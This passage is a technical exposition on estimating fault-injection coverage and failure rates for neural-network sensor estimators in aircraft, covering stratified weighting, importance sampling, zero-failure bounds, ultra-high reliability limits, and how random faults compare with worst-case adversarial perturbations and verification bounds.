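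Coverage depends heavily on the failure criterion. For example, an estimator might have no error with healthy sensors, but its angle estimate might shift by 0.5 degrees for each unit of offset in one sensor. If faults produce offsets between −10 and +10 units with equal probability, the error can reach 5 degrees.

| Largest acceptable error | Largest acceptable offset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 2 units | 20% |
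| 2 degrees | 4 units | 40% |
| 3 degrees | 6 units | 60% |
| 5 degrees | 10 units | 100% |

The network and the faults are the same in every row. An estimator's coverage figure is almost meaningless without its failure criterion, the limit that defines a failure. Delta-4 didn't need such a limit because a healthy node was either connected or disconnected.

The tester should also report how often the reference runs fail. If an estimator exceeds its error limit in 3 percent of runs with healthy sensors, 96 percent coverage under faults means the faults added only about one percentage point of failures.

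Adding an alarm brings in another conditional probability, the chance that the alarm sounds given that the estimate is unacceptable. Popov and Strigini show that testers can easily combine the two probabilities incorrectly. Suppose half of all sensor faults occur in cruise and half in manoeuvres:

| Flight condition | Faults that make the estimate unacceptable | Unacceptable estimates the alarm catches |
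|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 1% | 90% |
| Manoeuvres | 19% | 50% |
| Simple average | 10% | 70% |

The proportion of faults that are both harmful and undetected is 0.5 × (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.19 × 0.5), or 4.8 percent. Multiplying the average rate of unacceptable estimates (10 percent) by the alarm's average miss rate (30 percent) gives only 3 percent. This is too low because most bad estimates occur in manoeuvres, where the alarm is weakest, so it catches only 52 percent of them overall. In other cases, multiplying the averages can give too high a figure, so the result is not a safe bound.

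An alarm's coverage therefore depends on the network it monitors. If engineers retrain the network, its errors will change, so they need to test the alarm again even if the alarm is the same.

### Weighting the fault classes

Drawing faults in their natural proportions wastes runs on common, harmless faults. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the faults into classes, tests each class separately and then combines the results:

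ĉ = Σ wᵢ · ĉᵢ,

where ĉᵢ is the estimated coverage for class i and wᵢ is the probability that a fault belongs to that class, given that a fault has occurred. Here is an invented campaign with 400 runs per class:

| Fault class | Share of faults in service | Failures in 400 runs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 60% | 4 | 99% |
| Drift | 30% | 40 | 90% |
| Stuck value | 10% | 200 | 50% |

Pooling the 1,200 runs gives a coverage of 79.7 percent. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 91.4 percent. Pooling makes the estimator look worse than it is because stuck values account for a third of the runs but only a tenth of the faults in service.

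If the weights are known exactly, the standard error of the weighted estimate is

√(Σ wᵢ² · ĉᵢ(1 − ĉᵢ)/nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of runs in class i. In the example, this gives a 95 percent margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way. With 1,200 runs drawn at random from all faults, the margin would be about 1.6 points.

This calculation again uses the normal approximation. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, examined when the approximation is valid and developed alternatives, including Bayesian estimates and confidence regions that need no approximation. Of the three statistics they considered for the confidence regions, only one was practical to compute, and it was often more conservative than the other two.

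Weights are also necessary when one run stands for many. If a sensor sticks during steady cruise, the result may be the same for hundreds of possible starting times, so the tester can run only one of them but must then count it hundreds of times. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk study bit flips in a computer's memory. For one of their test programs, coverage was 54 percent when every run counted equally and 87 percent when each run was weighted by the number of faults it represented.

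### Fewer runs for the same precision

For a fixed total number of runs, the margin is smallest when each class receives runs in proportion to wᵢ · √(cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)). Common classes receive more runs, and so do classes with coverage near 50 percent, where the outcome of each run is hardest to predict. In the invented campaign, the best division of the 1,200 runs is about 359 for offsets, 541 for drifts and 300 for stuck values. The tester does not know the coverages beforehand, so they have to guess them or estimate them with a small pilot campaign.

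*TreeFI* applies this rule to bit flips in a neural network's weights and activations. Its classes are ranges of stored values, because flipping the same bit can change one value far more than another. For each range, TreeFI calculates how much a flip would change the stored value and converts this into a risk score r between 0 and 1. It then assigns injections in proportion to W · √(r(1 − r)), where W is how often values in that range occur. Finally, it weights the failure rate measured in each range by W.

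The table shows how much work it takes to test the activations of ResNet8, a small image classifier. The target for both sampling methods was a margin of error of 1 percentage point with 99 percent confidence.

| Method | Injections | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible fault | 9,437,184 | Not reported |
| Earlier sampling method | 740,354 | 7 hours 13 minutes |
| TreeFI | 34,934 | 28 minutes |

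TreeFI's estimates were also closer to the results of the exhaustive campaign, mainly because of the weighting. Across five classifiers, it needed on average 44.9 times fewer activation injections than the earlier method, and up to 72.1 times fewer. It also needed on average 11.2 times fewer weight injections.

These experiments tested bit faults inside classifiers, and a failure was any change in the top predicted label. The same approach could work for sensor faults, with classes based on fault type, size and flight condition. But TreeFI's risk score relies on the assumption that larger changes in a value are more likely to cause failures, which the battery test by Skoglund and colleagues did not support for sensor readings. A similar score for sensor faults might therefore assign most runs to the wrong classes. This would not bias the result if every class were randomly sampled and correctly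 weighted, but it would lose much of the reduction in runs.

A margin of 1 percentage point is also too coarse for many safety purposes. It is too wide to distinguish an estimator with 99.9 percent coverage from one with 99.5 percent, although the second fails five times as often when a fault occurs.

### Can harmless faults inflate coverage?

Schirmeier and colleagues argue that engineers should not use coverage to compare programs. Their example is a program that stores the letters "H" and "i" in memory, reads them back and sends them to an output. It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a single bit flip can occur in 8 × 16 = 128 ways. Of these, 48 corrupt the output, so coverage is 1 − 48/128 = 62.5 percent.

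They then add four instructions at the start that do nothing. The program now runs for 12 cycles, and a bit flip can occur in 192 ways. The same 48 flips still corrupt the output, but coverage has risen to 75 percent. Adding more idle instructions could bring coverage arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

Coverage can be inflated even if faults count only when the program reads the corrupted memory. Schirmeier and colleagues show this by replacing the idle instructions with ones that read the memory and discard the result, which again gives 75 percent coverage without making the program safer.

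The effect also appeared in real software. Adding checksums and duplicate data to a test program called SYNC2 raised its coverage from 87.07 to 98.76 percent. But the protected version ran about 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory, which exposed it to far more bit flips. The number of possible flips that led to failure grew almost sixfold, from 85.5 million to 502 million. In another program, the same protection reduced that number by a factor of about 1,600.

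Schirmeier and colleagues therefore propose comparing failure counts. If a tester samples N faults from a total of w possible ones and F of them cause a failure, the extrapolated count is

w · F/N.

This is a fair measure for memory errors because every bit is about equally likely to flip in every cycle. A program that runs twice as long will have twice as many flips, so the total w reflects its exposure.

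The objection also applies in part to sensor faults. Suppose 200 of 1,000 injected faults cause a failure, for a coverage of 80 percent. If the tester adds 1,000 offsets too small to cause a failure, coverage rises to 90 percent although the estimator has not changed. Weighting by fault class prevents this, because the tiny offsets then count only in proportion to how often they occur in service.

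However, the proposed remedy does not carry over unchanged to sensor faults. The tester chooses how many entries a sensor fault list has, and that number is unrelated to how often sensors break. A tester who tries a harmful stuck fault at 20 values instead of 10 may double the failure count even though the estimator is no worse.

Weighting cannot solve the problem when the compared designs have different sensors. Suppose an aircraft's sensors suffer 100 faults over some period, and 20 of these cause the estimator to fail. Engineers then double the number of sensors, but the network ignores the new ones. The same period now brings 200 faults and still 20 failures. Coverage has truly risen from 80 to 90 percent, but the aircraft is no safer. The ignored sensors are the real counterpart of the idle instructions. The fair way to compare the designs is by the number of failures over the same operating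 time, which requires knowing how often sensors fail.

This problem does not arise when comparing two networks that use the same sensors. If the testers apply the same faults, with the same weights, operating conditions and failure criterion, to both, the network with the higher coverage also fails less often under those conditions. Schirmeier and colleagues make the same exception for programs whose sets of possible faults are the same size.

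### Coverage under different conditions

Even a precise, correctly weighted estimate of coverage may not hold if the faults or operating conditions change. Popov and Strigini show that such a change can in principle move coverage to any value between 0 and 1. Coverage would be 0 if the new conditions produced only combinations that the system cannot handle, and 1 if they produced only those it can. Their model concerns software that checks other software, but they note that the problem affects every kind of fault tolerance.

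In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson injected faults into the Thor microprocessor while it ran a program on different input sequences. The estimated share of errors that escaped detection varied by more than five percentage points between sequences. For a system with 95 percent coverage, a five-point change could double the number of undetected errors or eliminate them.

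Popov and Strigini warn that a campaign's ranking of competing designs, like its exact coverage percentage, may not hold outside the campaign, although engineers often trust the ranking even when they distrust the percentage. In the sensor-fault benchmark by Brandt and colleagues, the best model depended on the type of fault, so a different mixture of the same faults could reverse the ranking.

Extrapolation is reasonable when the test changes only how often faults occur. Popov and Strigini give the example of exposing a computer to stronger radiation than it will meet in service, but with the same mix of particles striking the same places. Faults arrive faster, but there is no reason for the proportions of different faults to change. The extrapolation fails only if faults arrive so fast that a second one strikes before the system has dealt with the first.

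A sensor campaign could follow the same principle by drawing faults from maintenance records in their recorded proportions. Few testers have such records, but the rest can at least recalculate coverage with several plausible sets of weights. In the invented campaign above, raising the share of stuck values from 10 to 30 percent and lowering that of offsets from 60 to 40 percent reduces the estimated coverage from 91.4 to 81.6 percent, with no new runs. Coverage cannot fall below 50 percent, the figure for stuck values, whatever the weights, as long as real faults belong to the three classes and the estimator handles each class as it did in the test. If testers publish the coverage of each class separately, other engineers can apply the fault frequencies of their own aircraft.

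## From coverage to a failure rate

A fault injection campaign cannot measure how often an estimator will fail in service, because the tester chooses how many faults to inject. If one aircraft has a sensor fault once a year and another has one every day, the second would have 365 times as many estimator failures at the same coverage. To get a failure rate, engineers must combine the campaign's results with fault frequencies from another source, such as maintenance records.

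### Adding up the fault classes

Suppose faults of class i occur λᵢ times per hour on average, and each one leads to failure with probability pᵢ, which is one minus the coverage for that class. In a short time Δt, the probability of such a fault is about λᵢ·Δt, so the probability of a failure from this class is about λᵢ·pᵢ·Δt. If faults are so rare that two hardly ever occur together, the probabilities for the different classes simply add up. Dividing by Δt gives

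failure rate ≈ Σ λᵢ·pᵢ.

This is a simplified form of a reliability expression from Arlat and colleagues. They calculate the probability R(t) that a system survives to time t by adding two cases: either no fault has occurred, or one has occurred and the system has handled it. Let Φ(t) be the probability of at least one fault by time t. If the system handles a fault quickly or not at all, with coverage c, then

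R(t) = [1 − Φ(t)] + c·Φ(t) = 1 − (1 − c)·Φ(t).

For a constant fault rate λ and a short mission, Φ(t) is about λt. The probability of failure is then about λ·(1 − c)·t, which is the sum above with a single class. The full expression also allows for the time the system takes to respond.

Arlat and colleagues assume that nobody repairs the system during the mission and that the main danger is mishandling the first fault, not running out of spare parts after several. For systems with repairs, they use Markov models, which track the probability of each state, such as "one node lost". They found that the Delta-4 network would run at best 500 to 2,000 times as long before its first failure as a single node. Calculating the network's failure rate from that ratio still requires a node's failure rate from another source.

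### An example with three fault classes

The fault rates and failure probabilities in this table are invented.

| Fault class | Faults per hour | Probability of failure given the fault | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead sensor | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Drift | 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Small offset | 10⁻³ | 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 1.011 × 10⁻³ | | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The estimator fails about once in 417,000 hours. A small offset rarely causes a failure, but small offsets cause slightly more failures in total than dead sensors because they are 1,000 times as common.

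Average coverage is about 68 percent if the three classes count equally and about 99.8 percent if they are weighted by frequency. The failure rate is the total fault rate multiplied by one minus coverage, and only the weighted average gives the right result. The simple average would give 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per hour, more than 130 times too high.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012) uses the term "forced coverage" for coverage under a fault distribution that the tester imposes. Forced coverage is lower than true coverage if the system handles common faults best, as in the table, and higher if it handles them worst. If dead sensors and small offsets swapped fault rates, the simple average would still be 68 percent, but true coverage would be 11 percent. The NRC report suggests that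 equal weighting usually underestimates coverage, because designers concentrate on the most common faults, but it reports finding no study that had checked this. A neural estimator handles common faults well only if its training or choice of inputs happens to have that effect.

The example also shows how rare faults must be for the sum to be accurate. On a ten-hour flight, the sum gives a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, but the probability of two or more faults is about twice as high, at 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. If faults last until landing, the sum is accurate only if the estimator survives nearly all pairs of faults, so the tester should also inject some pairs.

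### Trials without a failure

If n trials produce no failures, the best estimate of the failure probability is zero, but the true value p may be higher. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ if the trials are independent. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 percent. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

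The Nuclear Regulatory Commission methodology derives the same bound but also gives a looser rule of thumb, that 1,000 experiments are enough for a coverage of 99.9 percent. If the system handles the fault in all 1,000, the tester can be only 63 percent confident that coverage is at least 99.9 percent. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes about 3,000 experiments without a failure.

To show that a fault class with rate λ causes fewer than r failures per hour, the tester needs about 3λ/r trials without a failure. For r = 10⁻⁹, this is 3,000 trials for dead sensors, 30,000 for drift and three million for small offsets. Common faults need the most trials because the estimator encounters them most often. The estimator in the table would not pass because it would fail about 3,000 of the three million offset trials. Engineers would have to improve it and then run the trials on the new version.

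At one minute per trial, three million trials take 50,000 hours of computing, or about two days on 1,000 processors. If the assumed fault rate is right, waiting for the same number of offsets in service would take three billion hours, an average of 1,000 hours per offset. If offsets are ten times as common as assumed, the bound on the rate of failures they cause is ten times as high.

### Importance sampling

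Measuring a small failure probability p takes even more trials than putting an upper bound on it. After n random trials, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by its mean) is √((1 − p)/(n·p)). If p is one in a million, a relative error of 10 percent requires 100 million trials. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) gives the large relative error at small p as the reason to use importance sampling.

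In importance sampling, the tester injects harmful faults more often than they occur in service and corrects for this afterwards. Let g(x) be the probability density of fault x in service and h(x) its density in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the estimator fails and 0 if it does not. The estimated failure probability is

(1/n) · Σ [g(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ)] · f(xᵢ).

If the test makes a fault 100 times as likely as it is in service, a failure under that fault counts one hundredth as much. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains that this weighting removes the bias. It also notes that the method needs many examples of failures to learn where to sample.

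Suppose a sensor's offset follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the estimator fails when the offset exceeds 4. The failure probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one in 32,000. If the tester instead draws offsets from a normal distribution centred on 4, half the trials fail. After weighting, 1,000 trials give the failure probability with a relative error of about 7 percent. Plain random sampling would need about seven million trials for the same precision.

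Suppose the estimator also fails when the offset is below −4. The true failure probability doubles, but a test centred on +4 will almost never draw such an offset. The estimated probability is therefore only half the true value, yet its relative error still appears to be 7 percent. The tester could avoid this by drawing half the offsets from around −4, but would first have to suspect that the estimator fails there.

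Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, warn that importance sampling can underestimate the failure probability of learned systems in this way without any diagnostic sign. Their proposed method aims for a reliable bound instead of an exact value. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with only two input variables and three separate failure regions, where an existing method missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. The paper's own method draws extreme values more often, which helps it find such regions.

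Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, applied importance sampling to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and chose each new test based on earlier results. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests. They then fitted a statistical model of where the network fails and weighted its predictions by how likely each approach was in service. The estimated failure probability was 0.58 percent, so plain random sampling would have found about six failures in 999 tests. The 57 percent failure rate in the tests mostly reflects how well the search found failures.

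Moss and colleagues used a simpler problem, with two failure regions and a known answer, to show why the search must also explore untested areas. After 90 tests, the full method's estimate was off by 4 percent, while that of a version that only traced the edges of the failures it had found was off by 94 percent. They caution that the 0.58 percent figure depends largely on the distribution of approaches they assumed, and recommend learning this distribution from flight data.

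Methods called importance sampling do not always estimate a failure probability. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses a network's gradients to choose which bits to flip in its weights and neuron outputs. It found harmful bit flips up to 15 times as often as random injection did, which makes it useful for finding weaknesses. But it reports the share of injected faults that were harmful without reweighting by how often each fault would occur, so this share does not show how likely the network is to fail.

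### Failures without a sensor fault

The runway detector's camera was working when the network missed the runway, so these failures do not belong to any class of sensor fault. The failure rate therefore needs another term:

failure rate ≈ λ₀ + Σ λᵢ·pᵢ,

where λ₀ is the rate of failures while all sensors are healthy. A campaign's reference runs can provide an estimate of λ₀, but only if they include enough flying time under realistic conditions. If an estimator exceeds its error limit once in 10,000 hours with healthy sensors, λ₀ is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about 40 times the total from sensor faults in the example. Better tolerance of sensor faults would then make almost no difference.

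A network can have a failure probability even though the same readings normally produce the same estimate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) explain that a conventional program does not wear out, but its surroundings supply an unpredictable sequence of inputs, so it fails at unpredictable times. For an angle-of-attack estimator, the randomness comes from gusts, manoeuvres and sensor noise, and the failure probability is the probability of meeting a combination of these that the network gets wrong.

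Butler and Finelli also convert failures per input into failures over time. If a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with a constant, independent probability p, its failure probability over t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(K·t) ≈ K·p·t.

At ten inputs per second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours requires p to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A neural estimator's successive inputs are far from independent because they come from the same manoeuvre, so counting failures per flight or per hour is safer than counting them per estimate.

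### Very low failure rates

Aviation rules often require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. But by the 3/n rule, showing that λ₀ is below 10⁻⁹ would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

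Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with the tester's prior beliefs. If the tester starts with almost no knowledge of the failure rate and sees no failure in t₀ hours, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the estimator has a 99 percent chance of running for the next ten hours without one, a 50 percent chance for the next 1,000, and only a 0.1 percent chance for the next million. A tester with strong prior beliefs could claim more, but the claim would rest mainly on those beliefs. For example, a tester who wants to show a 50 percent chance of a million hours without a failure after testing for only 1,000 essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

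Testing more copies in parallel does not shorten the test enough. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours, Butler and Finelli calculate that 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

Butler and Finelli also consider running the tests faster than real time, which works best for systems that rarely receive an input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second to 16 days for one with a single input per month. They see little use for this in flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second. Sensor faults are rare, however, so a few million injected offsets can represent billions of hours of flight. Faster testing does not help in the same way with λ₀, because the network processes healthy readings all the time.

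Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, since a small network can process recorded data much faster than real time and thousands of copies can run in parallel. It is harder to find billions of hours of varied, realistic flight data with known true angles. A simulator can generate any amount of data, but it would have to be accurate even for conditions that occur once in a billion hours. Testing can still support more modest claims. For example, showing that λ₀ is below 10⁻⁴ per hour takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure.

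### Do the assumptions hold for a learned model?

The first assumption is that engineers know the fault rates. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission methodology, they usually take component failure rates from handbooks or manufacturers and later need to check them against measurements. The formula needs separate rates for drifts, offsets and stuck values, so a single rate for each sensor is not enough. Such data is scarce, and Ceccarelli and Secci could not rank camera failures by risk for lack of it. In the example, if dead sensors were ten times as common as assumed, the total would rise from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour. The 3/n rule applies to field data too, so showing that a fault occurs less than once in a million hours takes three million hours of sensor operation without that fault.

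Some real faults will also match no class on the list. Littlewood and Strigini suggest cautiously assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption about its faults is wrong. Under that assumption, if only 1 percent of the faults in the example were of an unlisted kind, the total would rise to 12.5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, about five times the original figure. Untested faults would account for about four fifths of that total.

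Faults must also be independent, or engineers must treat those with a shared cause as a separate class. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. If they share a power supply that fails once in a million hours, a joint failure is about 100 times as likely. Testing may not reveal such a link. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failures, even though they would be about 1,000 times as common as if the programs failed independently.

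The same caution applies to using several networks as backups for one another. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Networks trained on the same data and fed by the same broken sensor have even more in common than separately written programs do.

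Like coverage, a failure rate holds only for the operating conditions of the test, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert it to a rate for other conditions. Some conditions also cause the faults. For example, an estimator might fail in 50 percent of probe blockages during icing but in only 1 percent of those in clear air. If icing makes up 2 percent of flying time, a tester who injects blockages at random times will measure a failure probability of about 2 percent. But if 90 percent of real blockages happen in icing, the true figure is about 45 percent. The tester should therefore sample conditions from the times when each fault occurs, not from all flying time.

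Finally, the model must stay the same. If engineers retrain the network to correct a failure found in a campaign, every parameter may change, and the network may fail on inputs it used to handle. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that a bad repair to ordinary software could reduce reliability by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can rule this out. In the example, engineers would have to restart the count towards three million clean trials.

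If a retraining method has produced a sufficiently reliable network n times out of n, and engineers started with no opinion about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will do so again. After ten successes, that is about 92 percent, which leaves about a one in twelve chance that the next network falls short.

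## Why random faults and worst-case perturbations give different answers

The coverage and failure rates measured by fault injection depend on how often each fault occurs. An adversarial test measures the error from the most damaging input change the tester allows, even if that change would practically never happen by chance. For an estimator with 450 inputs, this worst case can be about 21 times as harmful as random noise of the same overall size. The difference can be much smaller or disappear when the random error is an ordinary sensor fault, such as a constant offset.

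### The adversarial objective

Let x be the sensor readings, y the true value, f(x) the network's estimate and S the perturbation set. The tester looks for the perturbation δ in S that gives the largest error:

max |f(x + δ) − y|.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states this objective in a form that works with any measure of error. The perturbations in S usually have a size limit, so the result depends on how the tester measures size. The max norm is the largest change to any single reading, so a limit of 1 percent lets the tester change all the readings at once, each by up to 1 percent. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change to one reading leaves less room for changes to the others.

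Some tests instead look for the smallest perturbation that causes a given amount of harm. For a classifier, the harm is a changed label, while for an estimator the tester has to set a threshold, much like a failure criterion. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) sets a minimum change in a steering network's output. *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (2019) looks for the smallest change to a brain-wave recording that raises the estimate a chosen amount above the true value.

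Other tests measure the change from the clean estimate instead of the error. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) does this for regression. Suppose the clean estimate of an angle is 1 degree too high, and the allowed perturbations can move it by up to 2 degrees either way. The largest change is 2 degrees, but the largest error is 3 degrees, because the worst perturbation adds to the existing error.

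### Searching for the worst case

The simplest search uses the network's gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method. The method moves every reading by the full allowed amount ε in the direction that the gradient shows to be harmful:

δ = ε · sign(gradient of the error with respect to x).

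This would be the exact worst case if the error kept growing at the same rate up to the limit. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so a better attack takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the perturbation set, the attack moves back to the nearest allowed point. With a max-norm limit, this means cutting any change to a reading that exceeds the limit back to the limit. The procedure is called projected gradient descent, although here it increases the error.

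The search can still stop at a local peak, where every small step reduces the error although a higher peak exists elsewhere. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final errors for each image were similar, which suggests that the search is fairly reliable, though Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated, much higher peaks could exist.

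Random starting points also avoid a problem specific to regression. If the tester measures the squared change from the clean estimate, the gradient is zero at the clean input, so a search that started there would never move.

### Proving a bound

If a search finds a perturbation that causes an error of 4 degrees, the worst-case error is at least 4 degrees and may be larger. A search can therefore prove that an estimator exceeds an error limit, but the tester needs a mathematical proof to show that no allowed perturbation causes an error above that limit.

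The usual method is bound propagation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer. Take the tiny network

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and let x lie between −1 and 1. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between −1 and 2. The true range is only 0 to 1. The bound is too wide because it combines the highest value of one term with the lowest value of the other, although no single x produces both. Splitting the inputs at zero and bounding each half separately narrows the result to between 0 and 2.

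Proof tools use tighter bounds than this, but the calculated range can still be too wide, though never too narrow. If a search finds an error of 3 degrees and the proof gives a bound of 8, we still don't know whether the error can exceed a limit of 5. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) calculated such bounds for small networks that steer a simulated car from camera images, splitting each range of inputs into 16 pieces. With only four pieces, one of the bounds was 7 percent above the safety limit.

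Proofs can also take too long. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool left 2,994 of 60,000 proof tasks for image classifiers unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, although the winner did so only once.

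One set of tasks in the competition, from Collins Aerospace, uses neural networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from a time series of sensor readings. Some tasks change 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 percent, which resembles a sensor fault more than a tiny change to every input does. Another set contains hidden counterexamples that gradient searches have trouble finding, so a tool that treated a failed search as proof that no counterexample exists would give wrong answers.

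A proof can also bound an estimator's error over time. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) derives a bound on the long-run estimation error of networks that reconstruct a system's state from its measurements. The bound uses quantities that a tool can certify, whereas some earlier bounds depended on a function that nobody knows exactly.

### The gap for a linear estimator

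A linear estimator shows why random and worst-case errors differ so much. It multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A perturbation δ therefore changes the estimate by w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d.

Suppose first that the perturbation is independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation s on every input. The variances add up, so the change in the estimate has standard deviation

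s · √(w₁² + … + w_d²) = s · ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm of the weights.

To compare this fairly with the worst case, the worst perturbation should have the same length as typical noise. The expected squared length of the noise is d·s², so its typical length is s·√d. Among all perturbations of that length, the most harmful changes each input in proportion to its weight:

δ = s · √d · w / ‖w‖.

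It changes the estimate by s·√d·‖w‖, which is √d times the standard deviation for random noise.

| Estimator input | Number of inputs d | Worst case relative to noise (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine readings | 9 | 3 |
| Nine sensors over 50 time steps | 450 | 21 |
| Colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |
| 48 sensors with 4,000 samples each | 192,000 | 438 |

The first row matches the size of the angle-of-attack network that Brandl and colleagues tested, and the last row matches the size of the wind-tunnel estimator. Both models are nonlinear, so the factors are only a rough guide for them.

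Random errors mostly cancel because some raise the estimate and others lower it, whereas the errors in a worst-case perturbation all move it in the same direction. With nine inputs, Gaussian noise shifts the estimate at least as far as the worst perturbation of the noise's typical length about once in 370 trials, so a campaign of a few thousand trials would probably include several such cases. With 450 inputs, the probability is about 10⁻⁹⁹ per trial, so no random campaign would include one.

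For a linear estimator that already has an error e, Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the largest error is

|e| + ε · ‖w‖,

where ε is the largest allowed length. If the limit is a max norm instead, the sum of the absolute weights replaces ‖w‖.

### How the measure of size affects the gap

With a max-norm limit, the gap depends on the weights. Changing every input by ε with random signs typically changes the estimate by ε·‖w‖, while the worst choice of signs changes it by ε·(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). If all the weights have the same size, the ratio is again √d. If the estimator uses only one input, the ratio is 1, because no other input's effect can cancel the change. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) make the same point about single-input classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*.

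With a Euclidean limit, the ratio is √d even for an estimator that uses a single input. The noise spreads over all the inputs, including those the estimator ignores, while the worst perturbation changes only the input it uses. With 450 inputs, that input would change by 21 standard deviations, which is too large to count as a small perturbation. Part of the gap under a Euclidean limit can therefore come from how the tester measures perturbation size.

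Averaging more sensors reduces independent noise but not the worst case under a max-norm limit. If every reading can change by up to 1 degree, the average can still change by 1 degree.

Ribeiro and Schön give a more extreme example, in which adding inputs reduces the ordinary error towards zero while the worst-case error under a max-norm limit grows without bound. But in their example, the signal in each input weakens as inputs are added, while the allowed perturbation stays the same size. The worst case would not grow this way for sensors with a fixed range and a limit set as a percentage of that range.

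### Between random and worst-case

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study perturbations that are partly random. They choose a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, then look for the shortest perturbation within it that changes the label. With m = 1 the direction is entirely random, and with m = d the search is unrestricted.

For a linear classifier, they prove that with high probability

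length needed within the subspace ≈ √(d/m) × length needed without restriction.

A search limited to 1 percent of the dimensions needs a perturbation about ten times as long as a search over all of them does. This longer perturbation may still be small if the network is very sensitive to the worst perturbation.

The formula is accurate when m is large. For two classes and m of at least 250, the bounds put the length within about 15 percent of the formula's value with a probability of at least 70 percent. For a single random direction, the same calculation gives only a range of 0.31 to 33 times that value. The range is so wide because a random direction may be almost at right angles to the weights, and then even a large perturbation has little effect.

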